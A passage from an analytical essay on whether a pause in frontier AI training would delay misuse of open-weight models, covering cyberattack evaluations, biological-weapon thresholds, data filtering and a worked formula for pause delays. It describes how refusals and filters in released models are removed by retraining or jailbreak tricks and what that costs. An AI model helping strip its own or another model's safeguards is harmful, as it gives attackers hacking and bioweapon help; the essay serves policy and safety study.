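The study also started from fixes that Mozilla had already published, so it doesn't show that GLM-5.3 can find unknown flaws in Firefox. Nor does it show how well a beginner would do, because Epoch's researchers ran it. Even so, it shows that a person with some skill and $1,000 can use a model that anyone can download to build a working browser attack.

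### Where open-weight models still fall short

In October, Hacktron tested five models on a harder problem involving php2shell, a pair of critical flaws in PHP, the programming language used by roughly 70% of websites. An attack that exploits these flaws on one server rarely works on another, because the details depend on how each server is set up. Hacktron gave the models a working attack for one set-up and asked them to adapt it to another, on an isolated test server that they could reach only over the web.

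| Model | Weights | Result | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Closed | Succeeded | 3.5 hours | $100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | Succeeded | 6 hours | $131 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | Worked on a local copy, failed on the target | Over 20 hours | $26 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | Failed at the first step | Over 18 hours | $120 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | Failed at the first step | Over 20 hours | $4 |

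Hacktron had seen the same pattern in its work on other difficult targets, where open-weight models needed constant help and almost never produced a reliable attack. However, the table covers one target and gives one result per model. Hacktron also works with OpenAI, which made one of the two models that succeeded. GLM-5.3 used only $26 of computing, so an attacker could afford to try many more times.

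Kimi K3.1 Pro may have failed for a different reason. Ding and Anderson reported in November that Moonshot had reduced the model's offensive hacking ability before releasing it, as Tencent did with its Hy4 model. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best open-weight model on general tests, but hackers could apparently do more harm with GLM-5.3.

GLM-5.3 seems able to attack software it can practise on, but not yet a server whose inner workings it can't see. That would explain why it succeeded with Firefox and failed with php2shell. An attacker can install the same version of Firefox as the victim and practise on it, and an attack that works on one copy will probably work on many others.

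The gap between open and closed models is much smaller on easier problems. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini describe an earlier Hacktron test in which eight models searched the code of a small web application for 15 flaws. The maintainers fixed the flaws after the models' training data ended, so no model could have seen the answers. The open-weight models came close to the best closed ones. Claims that open-weight models have caught up in hacking usually rest on tests like this, and they are roughly true for common website flaws.

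The threshold for the hardest attacks therefore seems to lie between open and closed models, though Hacktron expects the gap to narrow.

### What happened in "Black October"

Five serious security incidents became public between 16 and 23 October, including the PHP flaws, a maximum-severity flaw in the software development platform GitLab, and the exposure of keys that vouch for the identity of websites. People on technology forums started calling the month "Black October". Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* notes that a newly disclosed flaw does not necessarily mean anyone has attacked.

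Defenders with closed or private models found the PHP flaws. According to Sundararajan's *Black October*, the company Calif used OpenAI's frontier models, and Google's security company Wiz used its own. Programmers had suspected since 2004 that such an attack might be possible, but nobody had made one work. Details then leaked before a fix was ready, and the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare said attempted attacks rose from thousands to millions.

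Few of those attempts are known to have worked. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* describes one confirmed campaign that took over 24 firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. The investigators found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' server but no direct evidence that AI had written the attack. Wiz saw no attack fully succeed on the systems it monitors, and nobody has publicly reported an attack using the most severe GitLab flaw. Criminals did exploit flaws in the media program Plex, partly to mine cryptocurrency on victims' machines.

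So Black October shows that closed models can find serious flaws faster than people can repair them, but it provides little evidence about open-weight models. Attackers may have used open-weight models to adapt the PHP attack, but there is no public evidence that they did. If Hacktron is right that these models can't do this reliably, their unreliability may have helped limit the damage.

### Lambert's second thoughts

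A few weeks before Black October, Lambert wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Claude Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". By his reading, GLM-5.3 had since reached the same level, its weights had been public for over a month, and little had visibly changed. He expected more security incidents as existing trends accelerated, but not a new level of danger.

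On 30 October, he wrote that he largely stood by this but was nervous about it. He regretted the word "fine" because he now expects software companies to go through an expensive and turbulent change in how they work. He still thinks some warnings in April went too far, such as the podcast host Rob Wiblin's prediction of "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. He considers Mowshowitz's prediction of chaos more reasonable, but notes that so far only people who run large digital products have had to deal with the chaos.

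GLM-5.3 provides a fair test of Lambert's claim. Its ExploitBench score is close to the one CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, so a model of roughly that strength has been public since late August. Attacks have increased since then, and the internet still works. But two months is a short time, and spies try not to be noticed. CrowdStrike published its findings 12 days after Vapor Panda's campaign began, but other campaigns may come to light much later. Lambert, who works on open models, also says he is not a cybersecurity expert.

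The same evidence weakens the case for a pause in one respect. If releasing a model as strong as Mythos Preview causes trouble but no disaster, delaying the next such release by some months prevents only a similar amount of trouble. A pause would do more good if later models are far more dangerous, but we can't tell from GLM-5.3 whether they will be.

### How close are open-weight models to helping with biological weapons?

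Anthropic assesses its closed models against two thresholds it set. CB-1 covers serious help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with new kinds. In its September 2026 system card, which describes a model's abilities and risks, Anthropic concluded that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

Open-weight models trail frontier models by three to seven months in other fields. If the lag is the same in biology, which is only a guess, an open-weight model would reach CB-1 by about April 2027 at the latest, and may have already.

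Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, thinks models are not yet capable of real harm but soon will be. Ding and Anderson quote him as saying that models' hacking ability, "and soon the bio ability", will reach that level. He has worked at both OpenAI and Tencent, so he knows both closed and open-weight models, but he did not say what tests he was relying on.

An open-weight model's dangerous capabilities depend largely on what it learned in training. *Deep Ignorance*, a study summarised in *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, explains that developers usually train models to refuse dangerous questions, which leaves the knowledge in the weights. To keep that knowledge out, the researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text from which they had filtered out material relevant to biological weapons. The filtering added less than 1%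 to the training compute.

The filtered models did little better than chance on tests of dangerous biological knowledge, but they kept their general abilities. They still scored well below ordinary models after the researchers trained them on 300 million tokens of the missing material. So a developer can choose to make a model that is strong in general but weak in dangerous biology, and general test scores may overstate how much such a model would help an attacker.

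However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it with the question, for example through a search tool. None of the defences the researchers tested withstood further training combined with supplied documents. GLM-5.3 also has more than 100 times as many parameters as the models tested, so the results may not carry over to models of its size.

The evidence doesn't settle whether the best open-weight models have reached the CB-1 threshold. No model, open or closed, appears to have reached CB-2, though this rests only on Anthropic's judgement of its own systems. CB-2 is therefore the clearest case of a threshold that a pause could still prevent models from reaching.

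### Small biological models are outside a frontier pause

Biologists also use models trained on genetic sequences or protein structures instead of ordinary text. These models help researchers predict the shapes of proteins or design new proteins, which is useful for making medicines and vaccines. Some of the same abilities could help a skilled person make a dangerous organism more harmful.

A frontier pause would miss these models. It applies to systems that exceed the best general models, and a protein model would not count as one because it cannot hold a conversation or write software. Many are also small enough to fall far below any compute cap aimed at the leading companies. Universities can build them too, as the academic near-copy of AlphaFold 2 showed, and would not be bound by an agreement between AI companies.

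But these models give little help to a beginner, who would not know what to ask for or how to make the result in a laboratory. They matter more for the expert attackers that CB-2 covers. They could also become more dangerous if a general model learned to operate them for someone without training. A pause could delay that by holding back general models.

### Why has availability not led to more harm?

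An attacker needs more than a capable model. Hacktron argues that today's models and known flaws would probably let a determined attacker break into most of the 500 largest American companies, yet nothing close to that is happening. It says this is partly because stolen source code and customer records are hard to sell and hackers risk prison. Recent attackers have targeted things that are easy to turn into money, such as cryptocurrency and access to AI models.

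Skill still matters too. When GLM-5.2 came out in June, Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that criminals wanted to use AI to expand their attacks but mostly lacked the skill. Much of the AI-written attack software researchers had found was not very good. A harness like ARTEX weakens this argument because it supplies some of the missing skill to anyone who can install it.

Low profits and the risk of prison hardly deter government hackers. Vapor Panda wanted information, not money, and is unlikely to face arrest in China. The main limit on groups like this was the number of skilled people, and AI agents loosen that limit. The argument that a capability can be available without causing harm is therefore stronger for criminals than for states.

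In biology, the remaining obstacles are more physical. An attacker has to obtain materials, do delicate laboratory work without supervision and avoid infecting themselves. Very few people want to cause mass death, and fewer still have the training to do it this way. A model may help with the planning but can't do the laboratory work. These obstacles have probably done more to prevent attacks so far than any lack of information, but a single successful attack could be far worse than thousands of computer intrusions.

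Defenders also use these models. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes using one to find and fix flaws in its browser. Hacktron tests open-weight models partly because it fears losing access to closed ones.

For each capability, the table shows whether open-weight or closed models have reached the danger threshold.

| Capability | Open-weight models | Closed models | Main evidence |
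|---|---|---|---|
| Running familiar intrusions against many targets | Reached | Reached | Real attacks, September to November 2026 |
| Finding common flaws in websites | Reached | Reached | Test by Pedhapati and colleagues |
| Turning published browser fixes into attacks | Reached | Very likely reached | Study by Epoch AI |
| Adapting a difficult attack to an unfamiliar server | Probably not reached | Reached | One small test by Hacktron |
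| Serious help with known biological weapons | Unclear | Reached | Anthropic's own judgement |
| Serious help with new biological weapons | Probably not reached | Not reached | Anthropic's own judgement |

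## What follows from the fact that released weights cannot be recalled?

A frontier pause can only affect models that developers have not yet released. People have already downloaded GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and they can make their copies more capable without any new release. A pause therefore achieves less if it starts after a dangerous model is released than if it starts before.

### What a developer gives up

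A company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, close accounts, fix a safeguard that someone has bypassed, and withdraw the model if nothing else works. AISI says that a developer who publishes the weights loses these options permanently, because people can copy the model, share it and run it on systems that nobody monitors. AISI calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

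Permanence is also one reason people want open-weight models. A hospital that runs one knows the developer cannot change it or switch it off, and criminals get the same assurance.

A developer can publish a safer version later, but nobody has to install it. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA, who warn that a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights. According to the two companies, compressing a model or training it for an ordinary business task can also accidentally weaken its protections while leaving its abilities intact.

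Attackers don't have to remove a model's safeguards themselves. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of open-weight models whose safeguards have been deliberately removed, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

### How much do built-in refusals help?

The main safeguard that stays with a published model is its training to refuse. CAISI tested this safeguard in GLM-5.2, using a copy on its own servers. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 cyber requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, even when the testers added publicly known tricks for getting around refusals. But it refused none of 10 tasks, each up to 300 messages long, that asked it to develop working attacks on a browser component. Security researchers make the same requests for legitimate reasons, so a developer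 cannot easily train a model to refuse them without making it useless to defenders.

GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than the US models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI tested the US models with the extra filters that companies include for customers, and tested GLM-5.2 without any, which explains part of the difference between them. The comparison is fair for judging misuse, because people who run their own copy of GLM-5.2 can leave such filters out.

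Anyone who holds the weights can remove trained refusals with little effort, so CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Refusals probably stop some careless or unskilled users, but they can't be the main protection against a determined attacker.

### How a released model becomes more capable

A model's abilities on the day of release are a minimum, because users can train it further, connect it to better tools, or let it make more attempts as computing gets cheaper.

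OpenAI measured some of these effects before it released gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking exercises.

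The biology version improved a lot. On questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained one beat the experts' score of about 20%. Most of the improvement across the biology tests came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The retrained model still scored below the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had created training data for that skill.

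After training on 264 exercises, the hacking version did slightly better on professional-level ones, but the difference was within the margin of error. It failed in all five simulated networks unless the researchers gave it hints.

A year later, further training improved hacking ability far more. GLM-5.3 completed over three times as many ExploitGym attacks as GLM-5.2, although Z.ai built both on the same base model. Few attackers have Z.ai's resources, and the two experiments used different models and tests. Still, a developer who found little room for improvement in 2025 might have found much more with 2026 methods.

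More attempts can also make up for some of a model's weakness. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional hacking exercises if it had 367 tries at each. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a private copy of some software for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention. Open-weight models are already cheap to run repeatedly, and if a dollar buys twice as much computing every two years, the same budget will pay for twice as many attempts with the same model two years from now. In biology, though, gpt-oss's scores stayed flat when the researchers had it answer each question many times and took the most common answer.

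Newer models can also help people modify older ones. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes this for specialised biological models, whose safeguards are becoming easier to remove with a general model's help. A pause by the leading companies could still help somewhat after a model's weights are released, because it would delay the next generation of assistants, but it would not affect the assistants people already have.

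### What can worst-case tests establish?

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked before release whether an attacker could train the model to reach "High" capability, which in biology means giving beginners meaningful help to create known threats. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the retrained models did not reach High. On all but one of the company's own biology tests, the retrained model scored below o3, an OpenAI model that was below High. On the remaining test, it scored one point higher than o3. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 with a browser. OpenAI decided that the added risk was small and published the weights.

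The decision looks reasonable on that evidence, but outsiders could check only part of it. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed the method under a non-disclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR found that OpenAI had not published its criteria for High capability. It also noted that the tests left out better-resourced actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result. Even if the start-up intended no harm, anyone could then download a model more capable than the one OpenAI had tested.

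OpenAI found that on most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level, which made releasing gpt-oss easier to justify. The next developer can make the same argument by pointing to gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of such releases could reach a dangerous level without any single one looking like a large step.

Other developers also have no duty to run such tests. Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations.

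### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

A developer can also filter dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models on 550 billion tokens each. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious keywords, about 8% of the main training set. In the last phase of training, a less strict version used a small AI model to check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones.

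Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training, but the filtered models had not caught up with ordinary ones after 10,000 steps. Training on unrelated text didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, though it quickly undid one of the best safeguards added after training. The researchers also tried teaching models false information about biological threats, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

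Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a run of 10,000 training steps costs less than $100 if the attacker has suitable data. They treat this as the cost of reversing the safeguard, but that is slightly too low because the filtered models had not fully caught up after 10,000 steps.

O'Brien and colleagues agree that computing power is no obstacle and expect data to be the harder part. The research dataset they used, together with its tests, cost over $200,000 to make, and it contains only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. An attacker would need the real material and enough expertise to select it, and someone with both needs less help from a model. Filtered models can still use dangerous documents that someone supplies, but this is less worrying because, as O'Brien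 and colleagues note, a person who can find the documents could also read them without a model.

Later studies tried to make the protection last longer or tested it on other kinds of models. Their results are hard to compare because they measured recovery in different ways.

| Study | Largest model (parameters) | What the developers held back | How long the protection lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Text related to biological threats | Not fully undone after about 300 million tokens |
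| Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* | 1.8 billion | Medical words and passages | About 10 times as long as a leading method of removing knowledge after training |
| Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER* | 1 billion | Medical documents, with training against medical knowledge | 2.09 million tokens, against 0.10 million with filtering alone |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Protein sequences from viruses | Undone for less than $80 |

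Rathi and Radford removed individual words and passages from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 7,000 times less compute. When they removed whole documents, the difference was only about 30 times.

Glarou and Jaggi added a second layer of protection by adjusting the model at regular intervals during training to make it worse at predicting medical text. For a 1-billion-parameter model, undoing this took about 20 times as much further training as undoing filtering alone. But that was still only 2.09 million tokens, roughly the length of 15 or 20 books, which is a small obstacle for anyone able to retrain a model.

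Filtering alone lasted about 3,000 times longer in *Deep Ignorance* than in *DETER*. Much of this difference probably comes from the tests. *Deep Ignorance* used questions about specific facts, while *DETER* measured how well the model predicted the text of medical articles. A model can quickly pick up the style and vocabulary of such articles without learning the facts. The longer figure is the better guide to dangerous knowledge, although it comes from a single set of models.

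*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative to data filtering in which the developer steers unwanted knowledge into certain parameters during training and then removes those parameters. Undoing this took as many steps of further training as undoing strict filtering did.

Several of these protections become stronger in larger models. In Maiwald and colleagues' experiments, the cost of undoing the filter rose faster than the model's size, and a model 20 times larger cost at least 30 times as much to restore. If their highest cost, about $80, grew in proportion to size, restoring a language model as large as GLM-5.3 would cost around $20,000. At the faster rate they measured, it would cost more, perhaps as much as $300,000. These are crude extrapolations from small protein models, but they suggest that size alone would not protect a filtered model from a well-funded group.

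Filtering is also poorly suited to protein models, because most of the data it removes is public. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. GovAI concludes from two studies that such filtering slows or deters people who want to misuse a model but doesn't block them. Maiwald and colleagues suggest restricting access to the most dangerous data as well.

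Partially filtering training data may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss. Its o4-mini model, trained without this reduction, was no better at biology than gpt-oss.

### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues think filtering training data works when the unwanted ability depends on precise facts that appear in a small share of the documents. Much of the knowledge relevant to biological weapons fits this description. A model trained without it can still write software, translate or explain how cells work.

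Hacking depends more on general skill. A model that can read a large program, find its mistakes and test a repair already has most of the skills needed to attack it. To remove this ability, a developer would have to remove much of what makes the model useful to programmers.

OpenAI's experiments fit this explanation. When gpt-oss failed at hacking exercises, it was usually because it used its time poorly, had trouble operating its tools, or gave up on a promising approach too early. Looking things up helped it make progress only 4% of the time, so missing facts were rarely the problem. The skills it lacked are the ones developers work hardest to improve, because customers pay for models that can carry out long tasks on their own.

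No filtering study seems to have tested hacking on a comparable scale, so a narrower filter, such as one that removes collections of ready-made attacks, might still work. But a model could probably learn these attacks by practising, as GLM-5.3 did on simulated tasks. Filtering therefore looks most useful for the risk where open-weight models may not yet have crossed the danger threshold, and least useful where they already have.

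### Why the date of a pause matters

An attacker can choose any model that has ever been published. If model i had capability c_i at release and users have since added g_i(t), the best capability available for download at time t is

A(t) = the largest value of c_i + g_i(t) among all models released so far.

A pause can keep new models off this list, but it cannot remove old ones or stop users from improving them. A(t) therefore never falls, and it can rise during a pause that every developer obeys. Suppose the danger threshold is 100 and a developer releases a model that scores 95. If all developers stop work the next day but users improve the model by eight points over the following year, it still crosses the threshold. To prevent this, the pause would have to begin while open-weight models were still well below the threshold.

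If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3's weights private in August 2026, people could not have downloaded the model that later turned Firefox fixes into working attacks. By October, Z.ai could not recall the copies people had downloaded. A pause by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could have prevented the release only by slowing Z.ai's earlier work.

Governments or companies can end a pause that turns out to be unnecessary, but nobody can recall released weights that turn out to be dangerous, which is an argument for pausing early. But an early pause could also mean months without better tools for repairing software and treating disease. If nobody can tell how close models are to becoming dangerous, the pause could last for years over a danger that never arrives. The argument for pausing early is strongest for abilities that could cause very large harm and that no open-weight model yet has, such as serious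 help with new biological weapons.

### Do old models become less dangerous?

The main reply is that although a release is irreversible, the harm it makes possible shrinks over time as defenders prepare for it. Defenders can run the same open-weight model on their own software and repair the flaws it finds. A browser attack built with GLM-5.3 stops working on computers that have the fix installed. AISI argues that defenders with access to the best closed models have a short time to find and fix flaws before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

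The reply is partly right for hacking, but companies keep writing new software with new flaws, and many organisations take months to install updates or never do. An attacker who retrains an old model or gives it a better harness may also find flaws that defenders missed when they ran the original version.

The human body can't be patched like software, so defending against biological misuse depends on much slower measures, such as vaccines, early detection of outbreaks, and the stricter screening of DNA orders that Özcan and colleagues recommend. A model that could help someone make a pathogen would therefore stay dangerous longer after its release than one that could break into last year's browsers.

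## How many months would a pause delay misuse?

If the leading companies stopped training for a year, they would probably delay the first dangerous open-weight model by one to six months. This estimate assumes that the danger threshold is six months of normal progress beyond the present frontier. If closed models have already crossed it, the pause would add very little delay, and if open-weight models have crossed it, the pause would add none.

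The estimate comes from a simple calculation, which is an illustration and not a forecast. Nobody has measured most of its inputs.

### The calculation

It is easiest to count capability in months of normal progress. Four quantities then determine the result:

- D is the length of the pause in months. It binds only the leading companies, and all of them obey it.
- x is the distance from the present frontier to the danger threshold.
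- L is the lag of open-weight models behind the frontier.
- s is the pace that open-weight developers keep up once they are level with the paused leaders, as a fraction of their former pace.

Without a pause, closed models cross the threshold in month x and open-weight models cross it L months later, in month x + L.

With a pause, open-weight developers continue at their normal pace and catch up with the leaders in month L. They then make the remaining progress on their own, which takes x/s months, so they cross the threshold in month L + x/s. That is x/s − x months later than without a pause, or x(1/s − 1).

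The delay also can't be longer than the pause. The leaders start again after D months and cross the threshold in month D + x, and open-weight models follow L months after that. So the delay to the first dangerous model that anyone can download is

the smaller of D and x(1/s − 1).

People who expect safeguards to fail, or thieves to steal weights, will care about the first dangerous model of any kind. Without a pause, that is a closed model in month x. With a pause, it is whichever comes first, the open-weight model in month L + x/s or the leaders' model in month D + x. The delay is then

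the smaller of D and L + x(1/s − 1).

The table shows the delay for a 12-month pause, a threshold six months beyond the frontier and a six-month lag. Both 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* and Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* put the lag at about six months, which is towards the upper end of the 2026 measurements. Without a pause, a closed model would cross the threshold in month 6 and a downloadable one in month 12.

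| Pace alone (s) | Downloadable model arrives in month | Delay to downloadable model | First model of any kind arrives in month | Delay to first model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 12.7 | 0.7 | 12.7 | 6.7 |
| 0.8 | 13.5 | 1.5 | 13.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| 0.25 | 24 | 12 | 18 | 12 |

The evidence on how well open-weight developers would manage alone pointed to a pace between 0.5 and 0.9. At that pace, a year's pause would delay the downloadable model by three weeks to six months.

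### What the lag does and doesn't tell us

The lag L does not appear in the first formula. If open-weight models were three months behind instead of six, the dangerous model would arrive three months sooner with or without a pause. At a pace of 0.8, the pause would still add 1.5 months. The length of the lag therefore doesn't show whether a pause would work. That depends on how much open-weight developers slow down when they have nobody to follow.

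The lag does matter for the first model, closed or open-weight, to have the dangerous capability. At a pace of 0.8, the pause delays that model by 7.5 months, six of which are the lag. Without the pause, only closed models would have had the capability during those six months. The pause removes that period, so defenders could lose their head start.

A longer pause does not always delay misuse further. At a pace of 0.8, open-weight developers cross the threshold in month 13.5, while the leaders are still 4.5 months from it. A two-year pause would delay misuse by the same 1.5 months.

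Starting the pause earlier does help, because open-weight developers must then make more of the progress toward the threshold on their own. The next table shows how long a 12-month pause would delay a downloadable model, depending on how far from the threshold the pause begins.

| Distance to the threshold (x) | s = 0.9 | s = 0.8 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3 |
| 6 months | 0.7 | 1.5 | 6 |
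| 12 months | 1.3 | 3 | 12 |
| 24 months | 2.7 | 6 | 12 |

A 12-month pause delays misuse by the full 12 months only if it begins at least 12s/(1 − s) months before the threshold. That is one year before at a pace (s) of 0.5 and four years before at 0.8. Few governments would stop an industry over a danger four years away, and nobody can tell that far ahead where the threshold is.

### Which side of the frontier is the threshold on?

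A pause cannot delay abilities that downloadable models already have, such as running familiar intrusions against many targets. It could still delay stronger versions of those abilities, but each stronger version has its own threshold.

Closed models have crossed some capability thresholds that open-weight models have not. Adapting a difficult attack to an unfamiliar server seems to be one, and serious help with known biological weapons may be another. Suppose closed models crossed such a threshold two months ago and the lag is six months. Open-weight models would cross it in four months whether or not the leading developers keep training, because the models and methods they are catching up with already exist.

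Restricting access to those closed models would delay misuse more than a halt to training, which would not delay it. If losing access slowed open-weight developers to 0.8 of their normal pace, their remaining four months of work would take five, a small delay of one month. Tighter access would also stop some attackers who now get around the closed models' safeguards.

Companies could also delay releasing models they have already trained. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* considers what would happen if American companies kept each new model private for six months longer. Chinese developers would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, so the true gap might hardly change. Such a rule can't undo what others have already learned from models on public sale.

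A pause in training helps most where no model has crossed the threshold, which seems to be true of serious help with new kinds of biological weapons. But nobody knows how many more months of progress a model would need to cross it, so the six months in the worked example is arbitrary.

### What other models of a pause imply

The closest published work is *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. Gan asks how long two rival countries could keep to an agreement to pause and, as part of the answer, models how quickly a follower catches up with a leader that has stopped.

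Gan's follower makes progress in two ways. It does its own research at speed a, and it learns from the leader, which closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap each month. This second source, which Gan calls diffusion, shrinks as the gap shrinks. If the gap is G when the leader stops, the follower needs

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months to close it. In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind but takes 12 months to draw level, and 81% of its initial progress comes from diffusion. A follower that kept the same initial speed through its own research alone would need only 6.0 months, and one with as much computing power as the leader 4.4.

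The illustration above assumes that open-weight developers keep their full pace until they catch up. If catching up takes T months instead of L, the delay to a downloadable model becomes the smaller of D and (T − L) + x(1/s − 1). With Gan's 12 months for T, a pace of 0.8 would give a delay of 7.5 months instead of 1.5. But Gan's follower moves at about 13% of the leader's full speed once it is alone, so a one-year pause would delay the downloadable model by close to a year.

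However, the 12 months is an assumption in Gan's model, taken from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. In it, AI forecasters estimate that China is four to eight months behind but would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. They reason that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American methods. That is plausible, but they give no calculation for the one-year estimate.

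Gan's 81% follows from these two estimates, so it is only as reliable as they are. In a simpler version of the model, diffusion would account for 58% of a follower's progress if it were eight months behind, and 94% if it were four months behind. Gan also models a future period in which AI systems do much of the AI research, and considers the danger of loss of control rather than misuse.

ChinaTalk's estimate falls in between. It puts China six to seven months behind now, and 13 to 14 months behind if it could not closely follow the United States. The difference of about seven months is a rough upper limit on how much time followers would lose if the leaders paused, because they would still have all existing models and methods. In the worked example, a seven-month delay corresponds to a pace of about 0.46.

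The other extreme is the access effect that Pilz and colleagues describe, in which cheaper training lets more developers afford a given capability. This effect does not depend on the leader continuing to work. If capabilities spread only in this way, s would be 1 and a pause would not delay downloadable models at all.

None of these papers calculates a delay to misuse. The last column below shows the delay calculated from their assumptions, for a 12-month pause and a threshold six months beyond the frontier.

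| Source | What followers owe to the leaders | Delay to a downloadable model (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues | Nothing | 0 |
| Range used here (s from 0.5 to 0.9) | Part of their pace once they are level | 0.7 to 6 |
| ChinaTalk | About seven months of progress | Up to about 7 |
| Gan | Most of their progress | Close to 12 |

The main disagreement is over whether open-weight developers would slow down before they caught up with the frontier. The best evidence comes from the period after GPT-4, when frontier progress was slow, and it favours the lower figures, although the leading developers were still releasing new models then. Gan's model is a good reason not to rule out a delay of more than six months.

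Several of these authors are more optimistic about pausing than the worked example suggests, partly because they ask whether the US would keep its lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that the US can slow down and stay ahead because its real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China. 80,000 Hours puts the ratio at roughly 16. In Gan's model, a leader could stay ahead indefinitely while using less than 1% of its computing power for capability research, compared with 50% at full speed.

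Staying ahead does not prevent misuse, though, because an attacker only needs a model that is good enough. Open-weight developers' present pace already reflects the chip shortage in China, so the shortage would reduce s only if progress beyond the frontier needed much more computing power than catching up does.

### How far to trust the assumptions

The first formula assumes that the leaders regain their six-month lead after the pause, but they might not. If open-weight developers had caught up and could learn from each new closed model almost at once, they would cross the threshold soon after the leaders did. Even if they had made little progress on their own, the pause could then delay a downloadable model by at most D − L, or six months for a 12-month pause, and a pause no longer than the lag would not delay it at all.

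Real pauses may well be that short. OpenAI's pause of late September ended on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so it can't have delayed anything by more than a few days. Rivalry with China would make longer pauses harder. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Amodei's view that pacing will be "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. If the leading developers would resume as soon as anyone caught up, the pause would end just as open-weight developers began to slow down.

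Progress is also less steady than the calculation assumes. If reaching the threshold requires another advance like the first reasoning models, open-weight developers might be stuck for years, and the pause would delay misuse by its full length. If it requires only more training of the kind that produced GLM-5.3, they might hardly slow down.

The danger also grows by degrees. Astral Codex Ten argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times more effective. A pause might come too late to affect the smaller increase but still delay the larger one. According to the same post, governments will react strongly after a first attack, which could end the free publication of weights sooner than any pause by the leading developers would.

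Cheating on a pause by a leading company matters less for misuse than for an arms race. A company that trained in secret would not publish the weights, so attackers would gain only if someone stole them. AI Futures Project warns that American companies are far from secure against government hackers. If the companies used a pause to improve their security, it could delay misuse, at least by states, by more than the formula gives.

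Finally, the pause could change the open-weight developers. Customers who wanted something better than the paused models would have to go to them, and researchers who wanted to keep building might too. If this raised the developers' pace to 1.2 times what it would be without a pause, they would reach a threshold six months away one month earlier. But they could also run out of money. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, and investors might be less willing to fund expensive research once there was nobody to copy. China might also choose to slow down, as AI Futures Project hopes. A developer that took the lead might even stop publishing its weights in order to sell access, in which case the first dangerous model would arrive on time but wouldn't be available to download.

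### Would progress jump when the pause ended?

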